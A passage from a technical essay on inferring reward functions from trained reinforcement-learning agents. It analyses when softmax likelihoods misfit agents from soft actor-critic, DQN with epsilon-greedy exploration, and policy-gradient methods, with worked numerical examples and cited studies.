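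Suppose the soft action value of a one-dimensional action is −10a². The softmax is then a Gaussian with variance α/20, and a target entropy of −1 gives α = 0.16. Doubling all the rewards raises α to 0.32 and leaves the behaviour unchanged. The final β therefore depends on the reward scale and the target entropy, so it doesn't measure the agent's skill.

Automatically tuning α doesn't in itself stop the policy from being soft-optimal. The entropy target applies to the average over states, so the agent can still be more random where its choice matters less, as a soft-optimal agent with a single α would be. But if α is still changing when training stops, the critic's values partly reflect older settings. Some researchers also change the target during training. Amos, Stanton and colleagues (2020) tuned a schedule for the target in *On the model-based stochastic value gradient for continuous reinforcement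 learning*, so α in their agents depends on how far the schedule had run.

### Two equally good actions

The Gaussian causes the most trouble when a state has several good actions that lie far apart. For example, a robot might be able to pass an obstacle on the left (a = −0.6) or on the right (a = 0.6). Both ways are equally good, and exp(Q/α) has a bump of standard deviation 0.1 around each. The soft-optimal policy goes left half the time and right the other half.

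A Gaussian actor can match the right-hand bump exactly. Its probability density there is twice that of the soft-optimal policy, which puts half its probability on the left, so the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per action. A wide Gaussian centred on zero could cover both sides, but many of its actions would steer the robot into the obstacle, and even the best such Gaussian has a KL divergence of 5.1 nats. The actor's loss is therefore much lower when it covers only one side, and chance events early in training can determine which.

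With k equally good and well-separated actions, the gap is ln k. It can be larger when the actions are not equally good. If the actor gets stuck on a peak that should receive only 10% of the probability, the gap is −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats.

These misfits are large. At 0.69 nats per decision, five decisions are enough to give odds of 20 to 1 against the soft-optimal model. The model causes even larger errors when used to infer goals. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that both sides are good or that only the right side is. If the robot goes right ten times, the soft-optimal likelihood gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that only the right side is good. But this robot settled on a side once, during training. If both sides were good, it would have had an even chance of settling on the right, and would then have gone right every time. The correct odds are therefore 2 to 1, and observing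 more decisions doesn't change them.

Minimising the KL divergence in the other (forward) direction would make the Gaussian spread over both peaks. Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021) compared the two directions in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*. In simple environments with continuous actions, the forward direction produced more exploration but worse policies. On a suite of standard benchmarks they saw no significant difference, and they suggest this is because the softmax mostly has a single peak there. If so, the Gaussian does little harm on those benchmarks, though they didn't test this explanation directly. They also found no significant difference with discrete actions, where an actor can give each action its own probability and so isn't forced onto one peak.

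### Policies with more than one peak

*S2AC* (Messaoud, Mokeddem and colleagues, 2024) replaced the Gaussian with a sampler that moves a group of candidate actions towards higher critic values while pushing them apart. If the sampler makes no moves, the algorithm, Stein soft actor-critic, reduces to ordinary soft actor-critic. The paper tested it on a point that starts in the middle of a plane, with two goals on the left and one on the right, all with the same reward. In 20 test episodes at each entropy weight, the new algorithm reached all three goals at every weight. Ordinary soft actor-critic did so only at large weights, where its movements became inaccurate.

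As α rose, the new agent also went left more often, which Messaoud and colleagues interpret as seeking future entropy. Soft Q-learning reached the three goals about equally often at every α. They count this as a failure, but it isn't clear that it is one. If the world had just three paths with equal rewards, a soft-optimal agent would take each a third of the time at any α. In the continuous version, the optimal proportions depend on how much room for random movement each route allows. Messaoud and colleagues didn't compute this optimum and compared the algorithms' trajectories only with one another.

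*Direct Soft-Policy Sampling via Langevin Dynamics* (Ki, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) removes the actor. Its method, Langevin Q-learning, starts from a random action and repeatedly moves it a small step uphill on the critic's values, adding random noise each time. With infinitely many, infinitely small steps, the result is an exact draw from exp(βQ). With a limited number of steps, the action tends to get stuck on a nearby peak. An improved version therefore starts on a smoothed copy of the value function, in which the peaks merge, and gradually removes the smoothing.

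Their test problem has a single decision with a two-dimensional action and eight reward peaks in a circle, alternately high and low. They drew 10,000 actions from each method and counted how many landed near each of the four high peaks. The other methods use diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action by refining it in steps and can represent several peaks.

| Method | Top | Right | Bottom | Left | Total |
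|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin, with smoothing | 24.0% | 25.6% | 24.3% | 25.4% | 99.3% |
| Langevin, without smoothing | 14.1% | 14.7% | 13.9% | 14.3% | 57.0% |
| SDAC (diffusion) | 22.7% | 22.7% | 23.9% | 23.4% | 92.7% |
| QSM (diffusion) | 11.8% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 11.5% | 46.5% |
| DIPO (diffusion) | 10.0% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 9.8% | 40.1% |
| DACER (diffusion) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At a high β, an exact softmax would put almost a quarter of its actions on each high peak, and the smoothed method comes very close to this. A flexible policy class is not enough to achieve it. DACER uses a diffusion policy that could represent all four peaks, but it is ln 4 (1.39 nats) away from an even split. According to Ki and colleagues, DACER collapses because it trains the policy directly to maximise Q.

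This isn't a full test of the softmax, because the shares don't measure the spread of actions within each peak, and Ki and colleagues chose β for their own methods based on average reward. Still, raising β barely changed the unsmoothed method's actions, so an observer who took β from its settings would have expected a much sharper policy than it had.

On nine simulated robot tasks, the smoothed method reached an average normalised return of 95.5, against 83.3 for the best diffusion method, 71.3 for soft actor-critic and 64.8 for a 2025 policy based on flow matching. Messaoud and colleagues' method likewise beat soft actor-critic on four of five such tasks. But a policy can earn high returns without being soft-optimal, and Ki and colleagues' agents almost certainly aren't soft-optimal, for two reasons.

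Their critic's target has no entropy bonus, so even with perfect sampling the agent would follow Cundy and Filan's self-consistent variant of the Boltzmann-rational policy, not the soft-optimal one. On the robot tasks, they also rescale the gradient to length 1 before each step. This stabilises training but discards information about how much better one action is than another, which is what β is supposed to act on.

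Many diffusion methods also draw several candidate actions and take the one the critic rates highest. In Ki and colleagues' main comparison, SDAC, QSM and three other methods draw 32 candidates. If the candidates came from an exact softmax over continuous actions, choosing the best of 32 would move the policy about 2.5 nats (ln 32 − 31/32) from that softmax. This is more than three times the gap for a Gaussian policy when two actions are equally good.

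### The agent's own critic and the true values

Soft actor-critic trains its actor to match a softmax over its critic's estimates. An observer evaluating a candidate reward function needs the policy to match a softmax over the true soft action values for that reward, but a policy can match its critic perfectly while the critic is wrong. Comparing the critic's estimates with the rewards and entropy the agent later collects would reveal errors in those estimates for the current policy, but not how far that policy is from the optimum.

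Tiapkin and colleagues measured the distance to the true optimum in a setting where they knew that optimum. They studied generative flow networks, which build an object (such as a molecule) piece by piece and are trained to produce each finished object x with probability proportional to a score R(x). A soft-optimal agent with α = 1 and a final reward of log R(x) does not generally do this, because extra paths raise an outcome's probability, as the hall's four doors did in the two-room world. On a grid where every move adds 1 to one coordinate, 20 paths lead from (0,0) to (3,3) and only one leads to (3,0). If the scores were equal, the agent would finish at (3,3) 20 times as often as at (3,0).

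Tiapkin and colleagues add rewards along the way that cancel this effect. The soft-optimal agent then produces each object with probability exactly R(x)/Z. Z is easy to calculate on two- and four-dimensional grids, so they compared this target with the last 200,000 objects an agent produced in training there. They used Munchausen DQN, a relative of soft Q-learning that also discourages sudden changes of policy. Averaged over three runs, Munchausen DQN approached the target faster than three algorithms designed for flow networks when all of them divided an object's score among its paths in the same fixed way. When the other algorithms could learn the division, one of them sometimes did better.

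This is good evidence that value-based training can come close to the true soft optimum when the actions are discrete and the world is small. But the measure covers only the objects the agent ends up with, and two policies can produce the same objects by different paths.

The evidence from larger problems is weaker. Tiapkin and colleagues report the correlation between log R(x) and the log-probability of producing x for molecules, with about 10¹⁶ states, and a rank correlation for strings of 120 bits. Munchausen DQN did about as well as the best specialised method, or slightly worse in some settings. Neither correlation would change if the policy were twice as sharp as it should be, so these results can't confirm that the temperature is right.

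They also explain why soft actor-critic learned a biased policy in an earlier comparison by other researchers. The agents in that comparison received no intermediate rewards, and automatic tuning had moved α away from the required value of 1. An observer would make a similar mistake by calculating the soft-optimal policy with a different α from the agent's.

### Using the softmax likelihood

A softmax over soft action values, recomputed for each candidate reward, is the sensible starting point for modelling an agent trained on this objective. The agent's own critic can't supply these values because it estimates them only for the training reward. If the critic is trained without an entropy bonus, as in Langevin Q-learning, the observer should instead use ordinary action values under the noisy policy.

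The inverse temperature β should be calculated as 1/α, using the final α in the training logs, and then converted to the original reward units if the rewards were scaled. Ki and colleagues, for example, multiply all rewards by 0.2 before training. If an agent trained this way had a final α of 0.05, β would be 20 for the scaled rewards but 4 for the original ones. Munchausen DQN needs a different correction. With softmax temperature τ and Munchausen coefficient m, it solves the problem with entropy weight (1 − m)τ, so when m = 0.9 the true β is ten times 1/τ. Plotting α over the last part of training also helps, because the final value isn't a reliable guide if α is still drifting.

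The observer should look for states with several good actions. With access to the critic, the observer can take a sample of states, climb from many random actions in each to the nearest peak in value, and compare the peaks' heights. A softmax policy should give noticeable probability to every peak within a few multiples of α of the highest, unless the peak is very narrow. If a Gaussian agent only ever uses one of these peaks, the observer should count its choice of peak once as evidence about its goal, but can count the variation around that peak at every decision. Without the critic, the observer may find other peaks by retraining the agent with a few different random seeds, since different runs can settle on different peaks.

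Finally, the observer should check how the agent chose its actions during the recording. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated soft actor-critic at its mean action, with the noise switched off, and 1/α doesn't describe behaviour recorded that way.

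## Agents that take the highest-valued action

An agent follows an argmax policy when its noise is switched off, and many other agents follow one by design. The best-known example is DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind used to train agents to play Atari games from the screen. A DQN agent uses a single network to estimate the value of every action and, apart from some random exploration, takes the action with the highest estimate. It has no separate policy network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that value-based methods usually add randomness from outside the policy, while in policy-based methods it is part of the policy.

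These agents choose based only on how the actions rank by value. They take the best action with the same probability whether it is slightly better than the rest or far better. In both softmax likelihoods, that probability grows with the gap in value, so both have the wrong functional form at any temperature.

### How a DQN agent learns and explores

After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, training moves the network's estimate of Q(s,a) towards

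r + γ max_a′ Q_old(s′,a′)

Q_old is an older copy of the network, called the target network, which the algorithm updates only occasionally. The training target has the same form as in soft Q-learning, but with an ordinary maximum in place of the log-sum-exp, so it has no entropy bonus and estimates the return from acting greedily from the next step on. If learning succeeded completely, the network would output Q*, even though the agent explored at random throughout training. For such an agent, the Boltzmann-rational likelihood uses the right values but converts them into the wrong action probabilities, while the soft-optimal likelihood gets both the values and the probabilities wrong.

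Most DQN agents explore with an epsilon-greedy policy. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (Schüler, Seabrook and Wiskott, 2025) calls this the most common form of policy in reinforcement learning. Designers often lower ε from 1 to about 0.01 during training, so an observer needs to know at what point in training a recording was made.

Other kinds of exploration noise can have the same effect. The agent in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) represents its chosen action as a vector with a 1 for that action and 0 for the others. It adds Gaussian noise to every entry and takes the action with the largest result. With two actions and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, it would take the lower-valued action 8% of the time, however much lower that action's value was.

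Inverse reinforcement learning has mostly not adapted to agents like these. Epsilon-greedy noise isn't among the three standard models that Skalse and Abate list, and recent methods such as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still use a Boltzmann policy over Q*.

### Two states and one temperature

An agent with four actions and ε = 0.1 chooses the best action 90% of the time and picks uniformly at random among all four the other 10%. It therefore takes the best action 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. Suppose it visits two states equally often, and the other three actions are each worse than the best by 1.0 in one state and by 0.1 in the other.

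The odds of the best action over any other are 37 to 1 in both states. A softmax produces those odds when β × gap = ln 37, or about 3.6. β must therefore be about 3.6 in the large-gap state and about 36 in the small-gap state. The single β that best predicts both is about 5.1.

| Action gap | Agent takes best action | β needed for this state alone | Prediction with β = 5.1 | Misfit (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
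| 1.0 | 92.5% | 3.6 | 98% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 92.5% | 36 | 36% | 0.72 |

The average misfit is 0.39 nats per decision, so about eight decisions are enough to give odds of 20 to 1 against the model. The softmax still fits much better than a uniform model, which would have a misfit of 1.04 nats. But the softmax predicts that the agent will usually choose badly in the small-gap state, where the agent chooses well more than nine times in ten.

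The compromise is close to the lower value because log-loss is very large when an event occurs that the model gave almost no probability. With β = 36, the softmax would give each bad action in the large-gap state a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, yet the agent takes one of them 7.5% of the time. The average misfit would then be 1.18 nats, worse than for the uniform model. A few random actions with much lower values are therefore enough to make the fitted model predict frequent mistakes in every state, even for a fairly reliable agent.

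Giving each state its own β would remove the misfit, but β would then cancel the gap, and the model would no longer describe how behaviour depends on value. If the rewards are unrestricted, a softmax can also fit perfectly, because rewards can be chosen that make the two gaps equal. A softmax with one temperature fits an epsilon-greedy agent exactly only if every worse action has the same gap in every state. Before using one, an observer should therefore check how widely the gaps vary under the candidate reward. The misfit may be small in a maze where every wrong step lowers value by about the same amount. It will be large near a cliff, as it was for MacDermott and colleagues' epsilon-greedy agents.

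### When the agent never makes a random choice

With ε = 0, the agent always takes the action it values most. If every observed action is the single best one under a candidate reward function, raising β makes each of them more likely, and the likelihood approaches 1 as β goes to infinity. The same is true of every other reward function that ranks the observed actions first, so the observer is left with a large set of reward functions that fit equally well.

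The agent's choices also don't reveal how strong its preferences are. In the two-room world, an argmax agent that goes through door A every time might value A at 1 and the hall at 0.9, or A at 1 and the hall at 0. An observer who fixes β in advance will get a misleading answer without noticing the problem. With β = 5, ten trips through A have a probability of 0.9% if the gap is 0.1 and 94% if the gap is 1. An argmax agent would behave identically in both cases, but the observer would conclude with odds of about 107 to 1 that the gap is large, and more trips would raise those odds further.

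A single action that doesn't fit the true reward causes the opposite problem. In a record of 1,000 choices between two actions, an agent might take the better action under the true reward 999 times, each time with a gap of 0.1, and once take an action that is worse by 1.0. The best β is then about 46, and even with that β the true reward gives the whole record a likelihood of only e⁻⁵⁶. A rival reward that happens to rank all 1,000 chosen actions first has a likelihood of 1, so one slip makes the observer prefer the rival by odds of about 10²⁴ to 1. If the observer had allowed for no noise, the slip would have ruled out the true reward.

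Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why agents that take the highest-valued action reveal less about their reward function than soft-optimal agents do. They studied when an observer can recover a reward function by watching soft-optimal agents pursue it in several environments, and gave an easily checked condition on those environments. The result also holds if another strongly convex function of the policy replaces the entropy term in the agent's objective, but it doesn't extend to epsilon-greedy or deterministic greedy agents. They note that these agents' policies show which action has the highest expected value but not how much better it is than the others.

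This limit applies to what a single environment can reveal, and an observer who can change the environment can get around it. Suppose the observer replaces door A with a door that gives A's reward with probability p and nothing otherwise. An argmax agent retrained in each version will choose this door when p is above 0.9 and door B when p is below 0.9. The switching point gives the ratio between the two rewards. Rolland and colleagues describe similar earlier work by Amin and Singh, in which an observer who can choose the environments recovers an optimal agent's reward up to a constant. This method requires many training runs, and each must be good enough to get close comparisons right.

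### A likelihood for epsilon-greedy agents

The observer can replace the softmax with a likelihood that matches how the agent explores. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) worked out such a likelihood in *Agents and Devices*.

Let k be the number of actions and m(s) the number that tie for best in state s under the candidate reward. The model gives each action the probability

(1 − ε′)/m(s) if it is one of the best

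ε′/(k − m(s)) if it is not

Here ε′ is the rate of actual errors. The usual ε also counts random picks of a best action, so ε′ = ε(1 − m(s)/k). In the four-action example, ε = 0.1 corresponds to ε′ = 0.075. If two of the four actions tied for best, ε′ would be 0.05, so ε′ can vary slightly between states even when ε is constant. Orseau and colleagues accepted this small departure because it let them average over all possible error rates exactly.

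To do so, they give every value of ε′ between 0 and 1 equal prior weight. Suppose the agent makes n errors in T decisions. The part of the likelihood that depends on the error rate is (1 − ε′)^(T−n) × ε′^n, and its integral from 0 to 1 is a standard one, the Beta function. The result is

P(actions | R) = Π_best 1/m(s) × Π_errors 1/(k − m(s)) × 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T,n)]

The first product runs over the decisions in which the agent took a best action, and the second runs over its errors. C(T,n) is the number of ways to choose n items from T. An observer therefore only has to solve for the best actions under each candidate reward and count how often the agent took one, without fitting a temperature.

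Suppose an agent with four actions makes ten decisions. One candidate reward, with a single best action in each state, explains nine of them, and its likelihood is 1/3 × 1/(11 × 10), or 1 in 330. Another explains five, and its likelihood is (1/3)⁵ × 1/(11 × 252), or about 1 in 674,000. The odds are about 2,000 to 1 in favor of the first reward.

The formula also gives a much better result for the record of 1,000 decisions with one slip. The true reward has a likelihood of 1/(1,001 × 1,000) and the rival reward 1/1,001, so the odds favor the rival by 1,000 to 1 instead of 10²⁴ to 1. That is still strong evidence for the wrong reward, since a slip is surprising from an agent that has otherwise been perfect. But a reasonable prior or a second slip elsewhere could outweigh it, and the odds don't depend on how much reward the agent lost by the slip.

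The formula needs some care in use:

- If every action in a state is equally good, the probabilities in the model add up to 1 − ε′ instead of 1. The observer should leave such decisions out of the count and give each action a probability of 1/k.
- Error rates near 1 describe an agent that avoids the best action. Schüler and colleagues use the same variant of epsilon-greedy for exactly this purpose, to simulate behaviour that runs away from a goal. If the observer doesn't want to count consistent failure as evidence for a reward, the prior should stop at the error rate of a random agent, which is 0.75 with four actions and one best.
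- If the training configuration gives ε, the observer should use it and skip the averaging.
- The likelihood depends on the reward only through which actions are best, so small changes to the reward usually leave it unchanged and then suddenly make it jump. Searches that follow a gradient don't work. The observer has to compare a list of candidates or sample from them.

Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, already used a likelihood of this shape, which assigns one probability to each of the best actions in a state and a lower one to each of the others. They chose it because it is simple and made their proofs easier. They compared a finite list of sampled rewards.

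### The gridworld tests

Orseau and colleagues wanted to calculate the probability that a moving object is an agent with a goal rather than a "device" that merely reacts to its surroundings. Their world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent model, the object's goal is to reach one of the balloons, and it moves there with epsilon-greedy errors. The device model predicts each move from the object's last move and the type of cell in front of it. It covers about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules and also allows for errors. Each model has a prior probability of one half.

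The experimenters steered the object themselves. The table gives each model's log-loss over the whole path, in nats, where lower is better.

| Path | Device model | Agent model |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Indirect route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changing goal along the way | 64.5 | 92.1 (30.3 if goals can change) |
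| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

On the indirect route, the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. On a grid, this means 15 steps in the wrong direction and 15 more to undo them, an error rate of 23%. The evidence still favored the agent model by 11.5 nats, or odds of about 100,000 to 1, because a simple reactive rule poorly explains how the object got to such an awkward place.

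A wrong assumption about an agent can make its behavior look like noise. On the path where the goal changes, for example, an epsilon-greedy model with one fixed goal has to treat a large part of the path as errors, and it fits the path worse than the device model does. Orseau and colleagues then let the goal change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), and the log-loss fell by two thirds. This extension didn't combine well with the exact average over error rates, so they averaged over 50 fixed error rates instead.

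For the random path, the best error rate was about 0.6. This is roughly what one would expect, since a random walker errs 75% of the time where one direction is best and 50% where two are. Neither model beat a uniform guess, which would have had a log loss of 138.6 nats.

These tests show that the likelihood can separate clear cases and tolerate many errors. They aren't evidence that it describes trained agents, because no trained agent produced the paths. Orseau and colleagues didn't try a softmax on the same paths, so the results don't show which noise model is better. The researchers chose epsilon-greedy because it was simple and popular in reinforcement learning research.

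### Greedy for the wrong values

The epsilon-greedy likelihood assumes that, apart from random exploration, the agent takes the best action under Q*, but a DQN agent takes the action with the highest value according to its network. Measurements of training runs show that this choice can be unstable.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single update to the network changes the greedy action. They tested two agents on 15 Atari games. DoubleDQN is a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation of values, and R2D2 is a larger agent with memory that learns from many games played in parallel. They took states from the agent's stored experience and compared the network's greedy actions before and after a single update. The action changed in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2. Each DoubleDQN update uses only 32 transitions,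 so nearly all of that agent's changes happened in states the update didn't use.

The greedy action changes faster during training than people in the field expected. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number is about one. Over ten million updates, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times.

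The greedy action keeps changing after performance has levelled off. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's play was arguably optimal, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. By comparison, ε was 0.01, so deliberate exploration affected at most 1% of decisions.

Schaul and colleagues also set ε to zero after the first 2% of DoubleDQN's training. In many games the agent learned about as well as it did with random exploration, because the constant changes in its greedy policy provided enough variety. When they also made the agent act with the slowly changing target network, performance collapsed in most games. A recording made during training can therefore look noisy even if the agent never explores at random. An observer who fits an error rate to such a recording will be measuring changes in the network.

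Most of this churn may be harmless. In many states, such as when the ball in Pong is still far away, several actions lead to the same result, so it doesn't matter which one the network ranks first. Schaul and colleagues tested this in Catch, a small game in which they could calculate Q*. Well after the agent had learned to play perfectly, the changes were concentrated in states where the true action gap was zero, and became increasingly rare in states where the choice mattered. In the Atari games they could measure only the gaps between the network's own estimates. Games and training stages with larger estimated gaps had less churn, and an algorithm designed to widen the gaps reduced it substantially. But redundant actions don't fully explain the churn in the Atari games, since most changes were not between actions known to be equivalent.

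A greedy agent makes a mistake less often when the mistake would lose more value, much as a softmax assumes. This is because small errors in the network's estimates can reverse the order of two actions only if their values are similar. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the network will rank two actions in the wrong order in about 8% of states where the true gap between their values is 0.1, and in practically none where the gap is 1.0.

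*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses an approximation that connects taking the highest-valued action with softmax. The method represents uncertainty about Q* with a normal distribution and averages a Boltzmann policy over it. As that policy's β goes to infinity, the formula for two actions becomes a softmax with its own β of 1.81/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimated difference between the actions' values. In the example, σ is 0.071, so the softmax's β is about 26. This second β measures the accuracy of the agent's value estimates, not randomness in how it acts.

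### Errors that repeat

When a trained network's weights are fixed, its wrong values are the same on every visit to a state, so an agent that takes the highest-valued action makes the same mistake each time. A softmax agent would instead draw a new action on each visit.

Suppose a state has two actions and two reward functions are equally plausible. The first action is better by 0.1 under the first reward function, and the second is better by 0.1 under the other. The network's values have the errors described above. An observer sees the agent take the second action on all ten visits. If the first reward function is the true one, there was an 8% chance that training would leave the network ranking the actions in the wrong order, which would lead to all ten choices. The correct odds are therefore about 12 to 1 for the second reward function. A softmax with a matching β treats the ten visits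 as independent and gives odds of about 50 billion to 1. An epsilon-greedy likelihood with ε = 0.1 does even worse, at about 6 trillion to 1, because it assigns each error a lower probability.

Mistakes can also spread between states. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, followed up the work on churn and analysed how an update in one state changes values elsewhere. For a small update on the pair (s,a), the change in another pair is approximately

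ΔQ(s₂,a₂) ≈ η × δ(s,a) × ∇Q(s₂,a₂)·∇Q(s,a)

Here η is the learning rate, δ is the error that the update corrects, and the last term measures how much the same weights determine both values. States that look alike to the network therefore tend to get the same errors. Tang and Berseth also describe a feedback loop in which the next update computes its targets from the shifted values, and these targets shift the values again.

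Tang and Berseth tested this with DoubleDQN in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In Breakout, the unintended changes in value accumulated over successive updates, and the share of states with a different greedy action grew with them. Adding a penalty for changing the values of a separate batch of states considerably reduced both effects and improved the agents' scores, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest. The improvement suggests that at least some of the churn is harmful, although a reduction in churn doesn't prove that the values are closer to Q*. Neither Tang and Berseth nor Schaul and colleagues measured how often a finished Atari agent's greedy action is suboptimal.

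An observer can allow for repeated errors by separating what the agent learned from how it explores. For each state, the model first draws the action g that the network ranks highest, using a softmax over Q*. It then treats the agent as epsilon-greedy around g on every visit:

P(actions in s | R) = Σ_g P(g | s, R) × Π_t P_ε(a_t | g)

P_ε(a_t | g) is 1 − ε + ε/k if a_t is g and ε/k otherwise. In the example above, this gives odds of about 12 to 1, however often the agent returns to the state. The formula still treats different states as independent, so it will be overconfident if the record contains many similar states. It has also not been tested on trained agents.

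An observer who has saved copies of the network from the end of training can use them to check roughly which greedy actions are good evidence of the agent's goal. If the greedy action in a state keeps changing from one copy to the next, it is weak evidence, because the final choice depended on when training stopped. Stable choices are better evidence, but copies from a single run can share the same mistake, which only separate training runs will reveal.

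### Stochastic agents with the noise switched off

People often train an agent with a stochastic policy and then have it take its most probable action or, as Haarnoja and colleagues do, its mean action. The result is an argmax policy, but its action isn't necessarily the best one under Q*.

In the two-room world, with α = 0.2 and A-best as the reward, the soft-optimal agent goes through door B 71% of the time. Switching off its noise makes it go through B every time, so it never takes the better door, A, and its average reward falls from 0.929 to 0.9. An observer who assumed that a deterministic agent maximises Q* would wrongly conclude, with certainty, that the hall doors give more reward than A. The correct model is an argmax over soft action values, calculated with the α from training, because the entropy bonus still determines which action the agent takes.

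Continuous actions can cause a similar problem even without an entropy bonus. Suppose the reward equals the action for actions up to 0.5 and is −10 for anything larger, so the best action is 0.5. For an agent that trains with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the best mean action is about 0.23. When the noise is removed, the agent still chooses 0.23. An observer who doesn't know about the training noise might infer that the agent dislikes larger actions.

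*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) proves that this loss can't always be avoided. For some problems, the parameters that work best with noise perform at least 0.28 L√d σ worse than the best deterministic policy once the noise is turned off. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, d is the number of action dimensions, and L measures how steeply performance can change with the action. The loss therefore shrinks with the training noise, and an agent trained with very little noise should come close to a true argmax.

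In practice, less noise also means less exploration. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports experiments with a simulated swimmer that had to move well while keeping a cost below a limit. The experimenters trained controllers at several fixed noise levels and then switched the noise off. The resulting deterministic controllers' performance depended on the noise level used in training, and an intermediate level can work best.

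The observer should therefore find out how much noise the agent had in training, even if the recorded behaviour has none. For each candidate reward, the model should solve for the best policy under that training noise, then take that policy's mean or most probable action.

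## Policy-gradient agents and PPO

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy directly, rather than learning action values and using them to choose actions. With discrete actions, the policy network usually ends in a softmax over scores. The policy is Boltzmann-rational only if these scores equal βQ*, up to a constant in each state, and policy-gradient training doesn't generally produce such scores.

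### How training moves the scores

The simplest policy-gradient method is gradient ascent on expected reward. Its updates depend on the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average choice in that state. Both values assume that the agent continues with its current policy, mistakes included. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, study agents with a separate score for every state and action. The gradient for each score is

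d(s) π(a|s) A(s,a) / (1 − γ)

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s. Scores therefore move faster in states that the agent visits often and for actions that it already takes often. Neither factor appears in Q*.

Suppose two states each have two actions with the same gap in value, and the agent starts by choosing at random in both. It visits one state ten times as often as the other. If the update steps are small, the log-odds x of the better action follow x + sinh x = c, where c is proportional to the product of the gap, the state's visit frequency and the number of updates. When c reaches 10 in the common state, it is 1 in the rare state. The agent then takes the better action 94% of the time in the common state and 62% in the rare one. To match these probabilities, a softmax over action values would need a β 5.5 times as high in the common state, although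 the gaps are equal.

More training doesn't lead to a stable β either. Without an entropy bonus, the best policy is deterministic, and a softmax can reach it only if the differences between scores grow without limit. Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent with small enough steps converges to optimal behaviour, provided training can start from every state. Any real training run stops before this convergence is complete, and they conjecture that convergence can be extremely slow.

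### A running total of past advantages

The natural policy gradient rescales each update to account for how strongly the scores affect the action probabilities. This cancels both d(s) and π(a|s). Agarwal and colleagues show that an update then multiplies the policy by an exponential of the current advantages:

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) exp(η A_t(s,a))

Here η is the step size after absorbing the factor 1/(1 − γ), so a nominal step size of 0.01 with γ = 0.99 gives η = 1. After T updates, the policy is

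π_T(a|s) ∝ π_0(a|s) exp(η Σ_{t<T} A_t(s,a))

Each action's score is the running total of its advantages during training. The formula also works with action values, because within each state they differ from advantages only by a constant.

If one action stays better than another by 0.1 and η = 1, each update adds 0.1 to the log-odds. An agent that starts at 50% takes the better action 73% of the time after 10 updates and 99.3% after 50. In a problem with a single decision, this agent is exactly Boltzmann-rational with β = ηT, so β measures how long training lasted. The agent has the same reward and ranks the actions in the same order after 10 updates as after 50, so an observer who read β as a measure of competence or strength of preference would be misled.

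When the agent makes several decisions, the total also includes values from early in training, when the agent still chose badly later in the episode. Suppose that in the two-room world door A still gives a reward of 1, but one hall door gives 1.2 and the other three give nothing. Under Q*, door B is better by 0.2. An agent that starts by choosing at random gets only 0.3 on average in the hall, so its first updates make it less likely to go there. With η = 1, after three updates the agent chooses well enough in the hall that B is better under its own policy. But by then B's total is far below A's. After five updates the agent takes B only 30% of the time, and it doesn't take B more than half the time until after the tenth.

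A Boltzmann-rational agent would take B at least half the time at any β, so an observer who recorded the agent after five updates and assumed a Boltzmann-rational likelihood would conclude that A gives more reward. The early deficit stays in the total, but later advantages eventually outweigh it. After 20 updates the agent takes B 89% of the time, while a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 20 would take it 98% of the time.

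The same accumulation occurs in some value-based methods. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) analyses value iteration with a penalty on the KL divergence between successive policies and shows that the penalty implicitly averages action values. Averaging helps because errors in separate estimates partly cancel. If the true gap between two actions is 0.1, and each update's estimate of that gap has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.071, a greedy agent using one estimate would rank the actions wrongly 8% of the time. Averaging 50 estimates reduces the standard deviation to 0.010, and the agent would almost never rank them wrongly. The real benefit is smaller because successive estimates from one network share many of their errors, and Vieillard and colleagues note that some of their assumptions fail for neural networks.

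A penalty on policy change vanishes once the policy stops changing, so the final policy is deterministic unless something else rewards randomness (Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara, 2021, *Geometric Value Iteration*).

### What PPO adds

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a practical relative of the natural policy gradient for neural networks. The agent first acts for a while with its current policy, and a separate value network helps estimate the advantage of each action it took. PPO then takes several gradient steps on this batch before collecting a new one. The steps increase the average of

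min( wA, clip(w, 1 − c_low, 1 + c_high) A )

where w = π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s) is the ratio between the action's new and old probabilities, and clip keeps w between the two bounds. The usual choice is the same number for both, often 0.2.

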